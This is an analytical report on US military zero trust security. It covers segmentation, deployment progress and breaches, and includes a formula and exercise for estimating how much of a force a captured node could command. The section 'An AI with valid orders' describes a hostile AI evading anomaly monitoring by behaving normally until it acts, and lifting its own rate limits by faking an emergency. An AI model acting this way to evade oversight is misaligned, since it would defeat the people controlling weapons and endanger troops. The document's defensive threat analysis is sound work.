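The policy engine can also check whether a request is unusual. Biometric Update's *Navy leverages AI to fortify zero trust authentication* quotes an official who contrasts a user logging in at 8 a.m. every day from a known device with an attempt at 2 p.m. from an unfamiliar one. In the second case, the system can prompt the user for further proof or alert security staff, instead of simply allowing or refusing access.

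Parts of zero trust have existed at the Pentagon for years. The Air Force built access points for its Cloud One platform that assess a user's device and identity before allowing a connection, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange Keynote* (2021). DISA has its own version, Thunderdome, which enforces access rules at more than 500 sites. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* quotes a DISA official as saying that identity is "at the center of everything".

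### What a stolen account still opens

Zero trust relies on dividing a network into small segments. Network staff let particular programs reach particular data on designated servers and isolate that activity from the rest, as an Air Force squadron commander explained in FedTech's *RCMS23* (2023). Randy Resnick, who runs the Pentagon's zero trust office, wants to stop intruders from moving sideways or breaking out of a small segment, according to GovCIO's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*.

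Suppose an intruder takes over a clerk's account on a connected network with 40 servers. If the network is defended only at its perimeter, he can look for weaknesses in all 40. With fine segmentation, he might reach only the ammunition server and two others. To go further, he would need a second stolen identity or a flaw in a server or in the controls between segments. The first prototype of the Army's NGC2 system lacked this protection.

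The thief can still do whatever the clerk could. If the clerk can edit stock records, he can make a battery that has run out of ammunition appear fully stocked, and an officer may plan a fire mission that the battery can't carry out. Fine segmentation limits how much of the force he can mislead, but it doesn't detect false entries.

In 2023, testers from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, broke into the network of an unnamed civilian federal agency without warning its staff and went unnoticed for five months. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* lists insufficient segmentation and overly permissive trust between systems among the agency's faults. The agency's staff also failed to analyse security alerts daily, so better segmentation alone might not have exposed the testers.

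### The Pentagon's 152 activities

The *DoD Zero Trust Strategy*, published by the Department of Defense in November 2022, sets goals and leaves the technical design to others. An accompanying roadmap divides the work into 152 activities. The military services and defence agencies must complete 91 of them, the "target level", by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. The other 61 make up the "advanced level", due in fiscal year 2032. According to the Department of War, David McKeown, a senior Pentagon security official, said in 2022 that national security systems might need the advanced level but that not every system would.

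These dates apply to ordinary information technology on unclassified and secret networks. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) gives provisional dates of 2030 and 2033 for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as power supplies and fuel pumps. Resnick's office had published guidance for operational technology by December 2025 and promised guidance for weapon systems "soon". Breaking Defense reports a 2035 goal for weapons.

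The Pentagon may therefore connect many weapons before it protects them with zero trust. The Army tentatively plans to field NGC2 about three years before the zero-trust deadline for weapons. In the meantime, zero-trust checks could protect a headquarters' software while the launchers that receive its orders rely on older checks.

The number of completed activities is also a poor measure of safety. The first entry in the DoD CIO's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* is an inventory of users, which should identify those with administrator rights and any applications that manage their own accounts. An organisation needs that list to write sensible rules, but the list doesn't stop an attack.

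### Progress by December 2026

John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said the department was "on track" to reach the target level by the deadline, according to the Department of War. But GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of 24 Pentagon business programmes had no plan for reaching zero trust by 2027. Greg Bird, a CISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, said that 20 of 24 major Pentagon programmes had begun adopting zero trust by 2025. He may have been using GAO's count, in which case "begun adopting" could mean little more than having a plan.

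The Navy alone had more than 2,000 programmes that needed help choosing, buying and installing the right tools before the deadline, according to *TechNet Cyber 2025 What You Missed*, conference notes from the technology seller Carahsoft. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had also not fully followed federal guidance in their plans. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

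There appears to be no public count of the Pentagon networks that have completed all 91 activities. In December 2026, about ten months before the deadline, outsiders could not tell whether the department would meet it. Bird argued that agencies should now show that their tools detect threats and limit attackers' movements, which would be more useful than another count of installed products.

### The Flank Speed assessments

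The strongest published result comes from Flank Speed, the Navy's unclassified Microsoft cloud for communication and office work, which has more than 560,000 users. The Pentagon's zero trust office sponsored two assessments by purple teams, in which attackers and defenders work together. The first, in summer 2023, tested the 91 target activities. The second, in spring 2024, covered all 152 target and advanced activities. According to the U.S. Navy, the second assessment took two months to prepare and a month to carry out, and Flank Speed achieved all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

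The second assessment involved an Army unit that imitates enemy threats, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, several Navy cyber organisations and Microsoft. Outside attackers make the result more credible than a self-assessment, but the Navy, which owns the system, and Microsoft, which supplies it, both took part. Navy defenders had reportedly trained for six months and dealt with every attack. In its announcement, the Navy did not list the attacks or say how many there were or how far any of them got.

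Purple teams also repair flaws during the attack. Resnick contrasted this with older tests, after which repairs often took nine months or more. This is a better way to improve a system, but the final score may be for a system that has already been repaired and whose defenders knew an attack was coming.

The Navy built Flank Speed from scratch, so its engineers could include the checks from the start. The results are therefore good evidence about a new office cloud, but much weaker evidence about a network of old servers and weapons. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, completed a report on Flank Speed in April 2024, but the findings do not appear to be public.

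The office's broader findings suggest that people are at least as important as the design. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022, found that even partial zero trust could help if well-trained, experienced defenders supported it. The office also said it lacked the staff and resources to properly imitate a hostile state's hackers.

### Old equipment and weak links

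Weapons and field networks are harder to protect than an office cloud. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assessed 12 systems against the threats they were likely to face and rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyberattack. The share rated survivable was higher than the 30% of the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. In some tests, parts of the system or its network were off-limits to the attackers.

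One gap concerns the software in air operations centres, where the Air Force plans and directs air campaigns. At a test site in February 2025, testers could not collect usable data on the newest version. DOT&E blamed operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and inadequate support from the programme office. A hostile AI might influence a large part of an air force through this kind of software.

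Attackers may also avoid the login. DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio seriously disrupted missions in fiscal year 2023. A gate that checks users before they reach a server may offer no protection against an attack that comes in through an antenna. Old equipment causes a similar problem, because a launcher's computer may be unable to verify a digital identity. Engineers can put a modern gate in front of it, but an infected maintenance laptop plugged in behind that gate would bypass the check.

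Constant checks also need a working link to the policy engine. A unit can carry a local copy of the engine and its rules, but without a link the copy won't be updated when headquarters cancels an account. Access that expires unless headquarters renews it has the same drawback as expiring permission to fire. A long time limit lets the enemy keep using a captured tablet, while a short one locks the unit's own soldiers out of their map when the enemy jams their links.

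FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) describes a July 2025 demonstration at Indo-Pacific Command that displayed a shared map on a commander's screen through a forward computer with zero trust checks. The article reports that the display worked but mentions no attempt to attack or jam it. AFCEA's *TNCyber 2026 Innovation Showcase* lists zero trust in "contested and disconnected environments" as one of three problems on which officials sought industry's help in 2026. There appears to be no public test of zero trust on a field network under both cyberattack and jamming.

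### An AI with valid orders

A misaligned AI with its own account on an approved server would pass the checks in the shells example without falsifying anything. If the rules allow the AI to task a missile battery, the policy engine confirms that permission but doesn't assess whether the battery should fire. An outsider who takes control of the AI gains the same permissions.

Monitoring for unusual behaviour may work less well for AI agents than for people. An agent has no normal working hours and may make thousands of requests a day, so an odd request is harder to notice. An AI that wanted to avoid detection could also behave normally until it acted.

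The Pentagon's list of activities includes a useful first step, a user inventory that covers "non-person entities", which can include software agents as well as machines. An AI with its own identity can have its own log and narrower permissions than the officer it assists. If it uses the officer's login, access controls treat the two as the same user.

The AI's authority to give orders needs further limits. Suppose a headquarters lets an AI direct 200 air-defence drones by sending each one a separate order. The commanders there could restrict the AI's authority in four ways.

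- **Split the authority.** Ten AI agents could each control 20 drones, so that one hostile agent misdirects at most 20. This gives little protection if all ten run the same model.
- **Limit the rate.** Without a limit, the AI might redirect all 200 drones within a minute. If the gate passed one order every six minutes and officers noticed the problem after half an hour, the AI would have redirected about five.
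- **Limit the area.** The gate could refuse any order that sends a drone outside a given stretch of coast. The AI could still attack friendly aircraft there, but it couldn't send the drones to the capital.
- **Require a second approval.** An officer, or an AI from another developer, would have to confirm each order. An officer who sees only the first AI's map may approve a bad order, and a second AI could share the fault.

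All of these barriers make it harder to fight. A system limited to one order every six minutes could not defend against 50 incoming missiles. The headquarters could lift the limit in an emergency, but then an AI that can declare an emergency, or make one appear on the map, could remove its own restriction. A second approval also takes time that a drone crew may not have.

The limits work only if the AI can't change them. An AI that directs drones should therefore have no administrative access to the gate, even if it would maintain the gate well. Public descriptions of the Pentagon's zero trust programme do not include limits of this kind on AI orders. Agentic AI was another problem that officials asked industry to help with in 2026.

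None of these limits addresses bad advice, because an AI can rank options for a commander without having the authority to issue orders. Giving the AI access to less data would reduce what it could reveal or combine, but would also make it less useful to the staff.

### The identity service as a new target

Zero trust moves much of a network's security into a few shared services. An attacker who controls the identity service can impersonate any user, and one who controls the policy engine can change what every user may do. The theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 showed that one such weakness can expose many organisations.

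The Pentagon is concentrating its identity services further. In December 2026 Ryan McArthur, an official in the chief information officer's office, said that the Pentagon and the military departments ran several large identity systems and needed to consolidate them (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*). A month earlier, DISA had sought a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity service (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's head, said that the department needs a standard architecture to move at the required speed (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

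There are good security reasons for using a single identity service, as well as administrative ones. If a soldier has accounts in five identity systems, staff must cancel all five when he leaves, and an intruder can use any account they miss. With a single service, staff can cancel his access everywhere at once.

The recent breach of Cloud One illustrates the danger of concentrating control. In *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, Stone and Satter cite a source who said hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators run the platform. The source compared the control plane to a universal remote. Cloud One used a zero trust design, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*. If both accounts are right, the hackers bypassed the checks on ordinary users.

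Cloud One hosts a system that gathers air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers took data or looked at either system. One of its anonymous sources called the breach "a big deal". The Associated Press's source took a less serious view of what seems to be the same intrusion. The Air Force would not comment. Reuters' sources said the discovery blocked updates to applications on the platform, so staff could not install fixes for newly disclosed flaws.

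Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) concluded that the requirements of zero trust keep changing, so it is never finished. This is sensible, but a central control plane remains dangerous because even a well-maintained one can have an undiscovered flaw.

Defenders of zero trust can reply that its central services don't have to run on one machine or have one owner. In a federated design, each organisation issues identities to its own people, and the other organisations decide which to accept. DISA has built hubs for this and linked unclassified networks with Canada. The same method could keep the American armed services apart. The Navy could accept Army identities for reading radar tracks while its own policy engine refused every Army order to a Navy missile. An intruder who controlled the Army's identity service could then impersonate any soldier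 but could not gain the right to fire a Navy weapon, because no soldier has it.

Commanders could also separate the people who issue identities from those who write the access rules, and require two administrators to approve any major change. This takes more staff and may cause more outages. The separation would be much less useful if the identity and rules systems ran the same flawed software, or if copies of one AI model maintained both. This design is technically sound, but it is more an option for the Pentagon than the direction of its current plans. On secret networks, DISA has preferred federation with allies to running several department-wide identity systems.

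### Compared with keeping networks apart

The Pentagon uses zero trust to add barriers inside connected networks, but also as a reason to connect networks that are still separate. In 2023 Lauren Knausenberger, then the Air Force's chief information officer, complained about having 22 networks at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. By then the Navy had moved the data on its separate nuclear propulsion network into a larger cloud network and was testing the security with simulated attacks, according to FedTech's *RMCS23* (2023). DISA has moved more than 900 sites onto its shared network in two years and plans to start moving all 11 combatant commands to a shared environment in fiscal year 2027.

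Each separate network needs its own cables, terminals and administrators, and someone has to patch it. Zero trust avoids much of this duplication but requires identity checks, gates and people to keep the rules up to date. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the costs. Zero trust is probably cheaper for new office systems, while an old weapon that rarely needs outside data may be cheaper to leave disconnected.

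When the links work, zero trust software can check a request in a fraction of a second, while a person may take minutes to copy a target from one network to another. In the Modern War Institute essay, Major Ryan McLean calls zero trust the "security wrapper" for data passing between sensors and weapons.

Zero trust most closely resembles a physical gap in the protection it provides. A strict zero trust network refuses any request that its rules don't allow, so, like a gap, it can stop some misuse that nobody foresaw. It also protects against intruders already inside the network, which a gap around an old, undivided network does not. But permissions tend to grow as users ask for exceptions, and a flaw in the gate or control plane can open a path that the rules were meant to block. A physical gap has no software to fail in this way, though a technician can still carry malware across it.

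Armed forces don't have to use the same barrier for every kind of data. An army missile battery could receive air force radar tracks through a zero trust network while its launch commands travelled on a separate circuit inside the battery. An AI on the wider network could still mislead the crew with a false track, but it would have no connection through which to fire the missiles itself.

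## Measuring how much of a force one compromised node could task

A separate launch circuit protects one missile battery. Assessing a whole force requires an estimate of the share of its units that would act on orders from one captured node, here called the node's reach. No armed force appears to have published such an estimate, but simple arithmetic helps identify the facts it would depend on.

### The reach formula

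The reach R of a node is a sum over every unit in the force:

R = Σ (w × p × q × h)

- **w** is the unit's share of the force;
- **p** is the chance that an order from the node arrives;
- **q** is the chance that the unit's system accepts an order that has arrived;
- **h** is the chance that no person or independent check stops an order the system has accepted.

Take an invented force in which crews operate 80% of the units and the other 20% are uncrewed. The captured node sends an order to fire on friendly troops. Crews stop such an order 95% of the time, so their h is 0.05. The uncrewed units have weaker checks and an h of 0.8. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6 for every unit, the reach is

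0.9 × 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 10.8%.

Uncrewed units make up a fifth of the force and account for 8.6 of those 10.8 percentage points. If half the units were uncrewed, the reach would rise to 23% with the same network. This supports Forethought's view that hacking becomes far more dangerous once machines replace soldiers.

If the force tightens its permissions so that q falls to 0.1, the reach drops to 1.8%. If the permissions stay as they were but an enemy jams the links and p falls to 0.4, the reach is 4.8%. Jamming also limits the rightful headquarters. If units accept and obey nearly all its genuine orders, it can direct about 90% of the force in normal conditions but only 40% under jamming. Well-chosen permissions hinder it much less.

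The value of h depends heavily on the order. If h rises to 0.9 for crews told only to wait another hour, the same node's reach is 47.5%. A command that disables equipment may need nobody's approval, as with the modems in the KA-SAT attack. If h is 1 throughout, the reach is 54%.

The formula doesn't fit bad advice well, because an officer who believes the advice issues a genuine order. Nothing in that order would make the unit's software reject it, and the crew has little reason to question it.

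An attacker can choose where to break in, so the average reach of a force's nodes matters less than the highest reach of any node the attacker could plausibly capture. If copies of one misaligned AI run at 30 headquarters, an analyst should treat all 30 as a single node. Weighting the units also takes judgement, since a battalion beside the capital may matter more in a coup than a division on a distant border.

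R is also only an average. Suppose q is 0.6 because there is a 60% chance that the attacker has stolen a key that every unit accepts. If he has it, about 18% of the force obeys him, and if he doesn't, none of it does. If each unit instead has its own key and he has stolen 60% of them, close to 10.8% of the force obeys him every time. R is the same in both cases, but a government might fear the shared key more.

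### Ten silos or one network

The formula assumes that the attacker already holds a node. Separation between systems also affects his chance of getting one. Consider three ways to organise the same force:

- ten equal silos, each with an independent 20% chance that the attacker gets in;
- one network with a single entry point, through which he has a 20% chance of taking everything;
- one network with ten entry points, each with an independent 20% chance, where any one of them opens everything.

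The table gives the attacker's chance of capturing the systems that serve a given share of the force.

| Share he needs | Ten silos | One network, one entry | One network, ten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 89% | 20% | 89% |
| At least 20% | 62% | 20% | 89% |
| At least 30% | 32% | 20% | 89% |
| At least 40% | 12% | 20% | 89% |
| More than half | 0.6% | 20% | 89% |

The force loses 20% of its systems on average with either ten silos or the single-entry network. With silos, it usually loses one, two or three of the ten, while with the network it loses everything one time in five. Silos are safer if the attacker needs at least 40% of the force, and the single-entry network is safer if he needs 30% or less. If he needs the systems in one particular silo, such as the one that serves the troops around the capital, his chance of taking them is 20% with either design.

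Lohn lists two opposing arguments about cyber conflict, that attackers must penetrate all defences and that they need only one success. If a force is divided into ten silos, each argument can be right about a different attacker. Any one silo may be enough for a spy, while an attacker who wants to command most of the force has to break into at least six.

The network with ten entries is at least as bad as the silos in every row. Armed forces could build such a network by accident if they connect their systems without internal barriers, as the US Army nearly did for data with the first NGC2 prototype.

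But a joined network may be better defended. If a full-time security team cut the risk of compromise at its single entry point from 20% to 5%, the average loss would fall to 5% of the force, a quarter of the loss with ten silos. The chance of losing more than half the force would still be about eight times as high as with the silos.

Capturing a system does not give an attacker command of every unit on it. In the invented force, an attacker who had taken the whole network could get only 10.8% of the units to fire on their own side. If the attacker had a 20% chance of taking the network, the expected share would be about 2.2%.

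### When separate systems share a flaw

The 0.6% figure assumes that each silo is compromised independently. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the attacker knows a flaw that compromises all ten at once, and that each silo's separate risk is 15.8%, which keeps its total risk at 20%. The average loss is still 20%, but the chance of losing more than half the silos rises from 0.6% to about 5.2%. If flaws shared by all ten silos were the only way in, the attacker would compromise them all together 20% of the time, as in the single-entry network.

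So an armed force that wants to know how much its silos protect it should look for what they have in common. AI gives separate systems more in common. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that a compromised AI supply chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risk. They count training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels as parts of that supply chain. They write about civil infrastructure such as power and water, but military systems can share all these parts too.

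*Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends a concept called "cyber separability" for dealing with the related problem of redundancy. The concept presumably concerns whether one attack could disable both a system and its backup. If it could, counting the backup as protection would be a mistake.

### Attack graphs and the identity snowball

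Security researchers use attack graphs to work out how far an intruder could get. An attack graph maps the things an intruder could control, such as machines and accounts, and an arrow from one to another means that control of the first gives control of the second. If a clerk has logged in to a laptop, an arrow runs from the laptop to her account, because whoever controls the laptop can act in her name. If her account has administrator rights on a server, another arrow runs from the account to the server. An intruder who captures the laptop can therefore take control of her account and then the server.

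In *Heat-ray*, the Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) drew such a graph for one organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using records from eight and a half days in March 2007. They were looking for what they called identity snowball attacks, in which an intruder takes over one machine, uses the identities and rights of the people logged in to it to take over more, and repeats the process.

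The researchers picked 1,000 starting machines at random. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines. Software then proposed changes to permissions and logins, and the researchers accepted those that should not stop anyone working. After ten rounds they had accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposed changes, and only 41 of the 1,000 starting machines still gave access to more than 1,000 others. The exercise took less than three hours.

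Simpler rules worked much less well. Limiting powerful accounts to logging in on one machine each still left 776 of the 1,000 starting machines dangerous. The worst exposures often came from decisions that looked reasonable locally, such as giving a group of several thousand people administrator rights on a machine that "everyone" might need.

The study suggests that a large network can become much safer without anyone disconnecting it, which is encouraging for people who want to connect military systems. But the researchers calculated these results on a graph and did not attack the improved network. They also studied only one organisation in detail, because the data would serve as a map for attackers. And they measured control of computers, which covers something like p and q in the reach formula but not h, since an intruder who controls a gun crew's tablet still has to fool the crew.

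The more recent *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (Herttuainen, Kuikka and Kaski, 2025) assigns probabilities to the arrows. It multiplies the chance that an attack gets across the network by the chance that the attacker can exploit the flaw at the other end. This is close to p × q, but it estimates the success of a break-in rather than of an order.

The method treats different routes to the same target as independent. If two routes each work 30% of the time, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting through on at least one. If both depend on the same flaw, the chance is 30%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger to a single target with several routes to it, but in the ten-silo example it understated the danger of losing most of the silos.

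Herttuainen and colleagues get the probability of exploiting a flaw from a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. They try different values for the probability of getting across the network instead of estimating it. They note that experts often have to build an attack graph by hand. That is manageable for one company's network, but a large job for an armed force whose equipment and connections keep changing.

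### What happens when a network loses its hubs

Some networks depend on a few well-connected hubs, while in others each node has roughly the same number of links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the two types in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). In a network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes, counted in links, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network without hubs, both kinds of removal had about the same effect.

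They found a similar pattern on a map of the internet. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

Both experiments were about lost connections, so they mainly concern an attacker who wants to disable a force. One of their illustrations is more relevant to how much of a network a node can reach. It compares two networks with 130 nodes each and the same number of links, only one of which has hubs. The five best-connected nodes were directly linked to more than 60% of the nodes in the network with hubs, but only 27% in the other. A military network built around a few shared platforms would presumably give an intruder at one of them a similar advantage, provided the links carry orders and units accept them.

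The owner may also be able to stop most of a hostile AI's orders by switching off a few hubs.

Kott, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Abdelzaher apply this kind of research to military command in *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016). They argue that extra links give a force more ways to keep going when something fails, but also create hidden paths along which one failure can cause another. Some of those paths run through people, since two devices with no cable between them are still connected, in a sense, if their owners talk to each other.

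They also cite experiments on command staffs in which more information sometimes paralysed decision-makers, and closer collaboration sometimes led them to accept a wrong interpretation. This matters for h. If ten officers each have an independent 20% chance of spotting a false order, the chance that all ten miss it is about 11%, but if they all rely on the same wrong interpretation, it may be close to 80%.

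### Cascades between dependent networks

Networks can depend on one another as well as on their own hubs. Command software needs radios and power, which may in turn need software to manage them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which every node needs one partner in the other. They removed some nodes at random, then removed every node that had lost its partner or its connection to the main body of its own network. Each round of losses in one network could cause more losses in the other.

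In the model, a single random network holds together if its nodes average more than one link each. Two dependent networks need an average of about 2.45. With four links per node, a single network collapses after losing 75% of its nodes, but the dependent pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39%. The pair also fails suddenly. At the critical point, about 31% of the nodes still work, but slightly more damage leaves almost none working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, contrasts this abrupt collapse with the continuous decline of an isolated network.

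Hubs make dependent networks more fragile even when failures are random, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner. A military planner could conclude that a headquarters should not rely on a single minor radio relay or server. But the model applies to equipment that stops working, and a hostile AI that wants to command a force has a reason to keep the force's links working, because it needs them too.

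Having each node depend on exactly one partner is also harsher than most military arrangements. A headquarters may have satellite links, radio and cable, so it can lose one and still communicate.

### Military studies of kill webs

Chinese researchers applied this model to combat in *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (Yu, Xiao and Cui, 2022). Yu and Xiao worked at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan. The simulated force had 150 sensing, processing, command and attack nodes, supported by 100 communications nodes. Each combat node depended on five communications nodes and could tolerate losing some of them. The study measured how many complete kill chains survived an attack and the size of the largest part of the network that was still connected.

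Deliberate attacks generally did more harm than random ones, but the difference depended on the network's layout. In networks without strong hubs, targeting the best-connected communications nodes did almost no more harm than attacking at random. The force survived better when its nodes could tolerate more lost links, up to a limit. In some simulations, it had no complete kill chain left while more than half the communications network still held together, so working communications are a poor sign that a force can still fight.

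*Complex Electromagnetic Space Combat System-of-systems Modeling and Key Node Identification Method* (2025) ranks nodes by how many combat cycles disappear when each one is removed. A combat cycle runs from a target through a sensor and a decision-maker to a weapon, and back to the target. The method identified sensing and jamming nodes that rankings based only on the layout of the communications network missed. Estimates of a compromised node's reach should likewise account for what the node does as well as how many links it has.

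Both studies are about breaking an enemy's kill web, and neither estimates how many units would obey a captured node. An analyst could adapt the method by counting the sensors and weapons that an intruder could direct from each node, instead of the kill chains lost when that node is removed. The analyst would still need data from a real force to estimate q and h.

American researchers have approached the problem through mission-dependency analysis, in which an analyst starts with a task such as intercepting a missile, lists the functions it needs, and traces each function to the computers that support it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*, Musman, Temin and colleagues at MITRE considered it "virtually impossible" to determine an attack's effect on a mission with the methods then available.

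RAND's *Ensuring U.S. Air Force Operations During Cyber Attacks Against Combat Support Systems* also concludes that analyzing every possible attack on every system would be impractical, and that the analysis would be out of date before anyone finished it. It instead proposes a sequence of steps to find the functions and systems most likely to cause trouble. An estimate of reach would probably have to work the same way, starting with a few shared platforms and the weapons they can send orders to. It would also need repeating after major software updates, because one change to permissions could alter q for thousands of units.

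### What outsiders cannot observe

The public can find rough figures for w, such as how many aircraft or divisions a country has. The other terms depend mostly on details that armed forces keep secret:

- how many weapons are armed, fuelled and connected on an ordinary day;
- which weapons act on a digital order without a person receiving it;
- whether a weapon checks the sender's authority or only the format and signature of the order;
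- how many units accept the same cryptographic keys;
- which supposedly separate systems share software, an AI model or a contractor's update service;
- how often crews have obeyed false orders in tests.

Much of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the nodes with the greatest reach would show an attacker where to start. A force could give the full figures to auditors with security clearances and publish only whether its highest reach had risen or fallen since the last test. Outsiders could not check the calculations, but they could see whether new barriers were keeping up with new connections.

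### An exercise to measure p, q and h

An armed force could measure the missing terms by adapting the red-team exercise that CNAS proposed. The red team would control one node and send harmless false orders from it. The weapons would carry no live ammunition, and a small group of umpires would know which orders were false and could stop any of them.

To measure p, the umpires would count how many orders arrive, first with good links and then under jamming. They would also need to record delays, because an order that arrives too late to be useful should not count as a success.

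To measure q, testers would count how many of the delivered orders each unit's software accepts. The red team should try valid orders from the captured node, orders that node isn't permitted to give, and orders made to look as if they came from another headquarters. A single overall rate would hide differences between these types, since a system might reject nearly all orders with forged signatures but accept every order from a valid account.

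The value of h is the hardest to measure, because crews who expect a false order will look for one. The umpires would have to mix a few false orders into days of routine work and vary how suspicious those orders look. They should also count the genuine orders that crews refuse, because a crew that questions everything would score well against a hostile AI but perform badly in a battle.

Even a careful exercise would leave a wide margin of error. If two crews out of 40 obey a false order, the best estimate of h is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. In the invented force, that uncertainty alone would put the reach between about 9% and 16%. Uncrewed units are easier to test because the red team can send the same order to the same software hundreds of times, although these tests would miss a hidden trigger that the testers never set off.

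To learn whether silos help, the force would have to run the exercise twice with the same attackers and time limit, once with its systems joined and once with them separate. After the red team breaks into one silo, it should try the same method on the others. If the method works on most of them, the force has fewer independent silos than its organisation chart shows. The umpires should also record how quickly the force intercepts missiles or finds targets in each run, since a small reduction in the attackers' reach might not be worth a large loss of speed.
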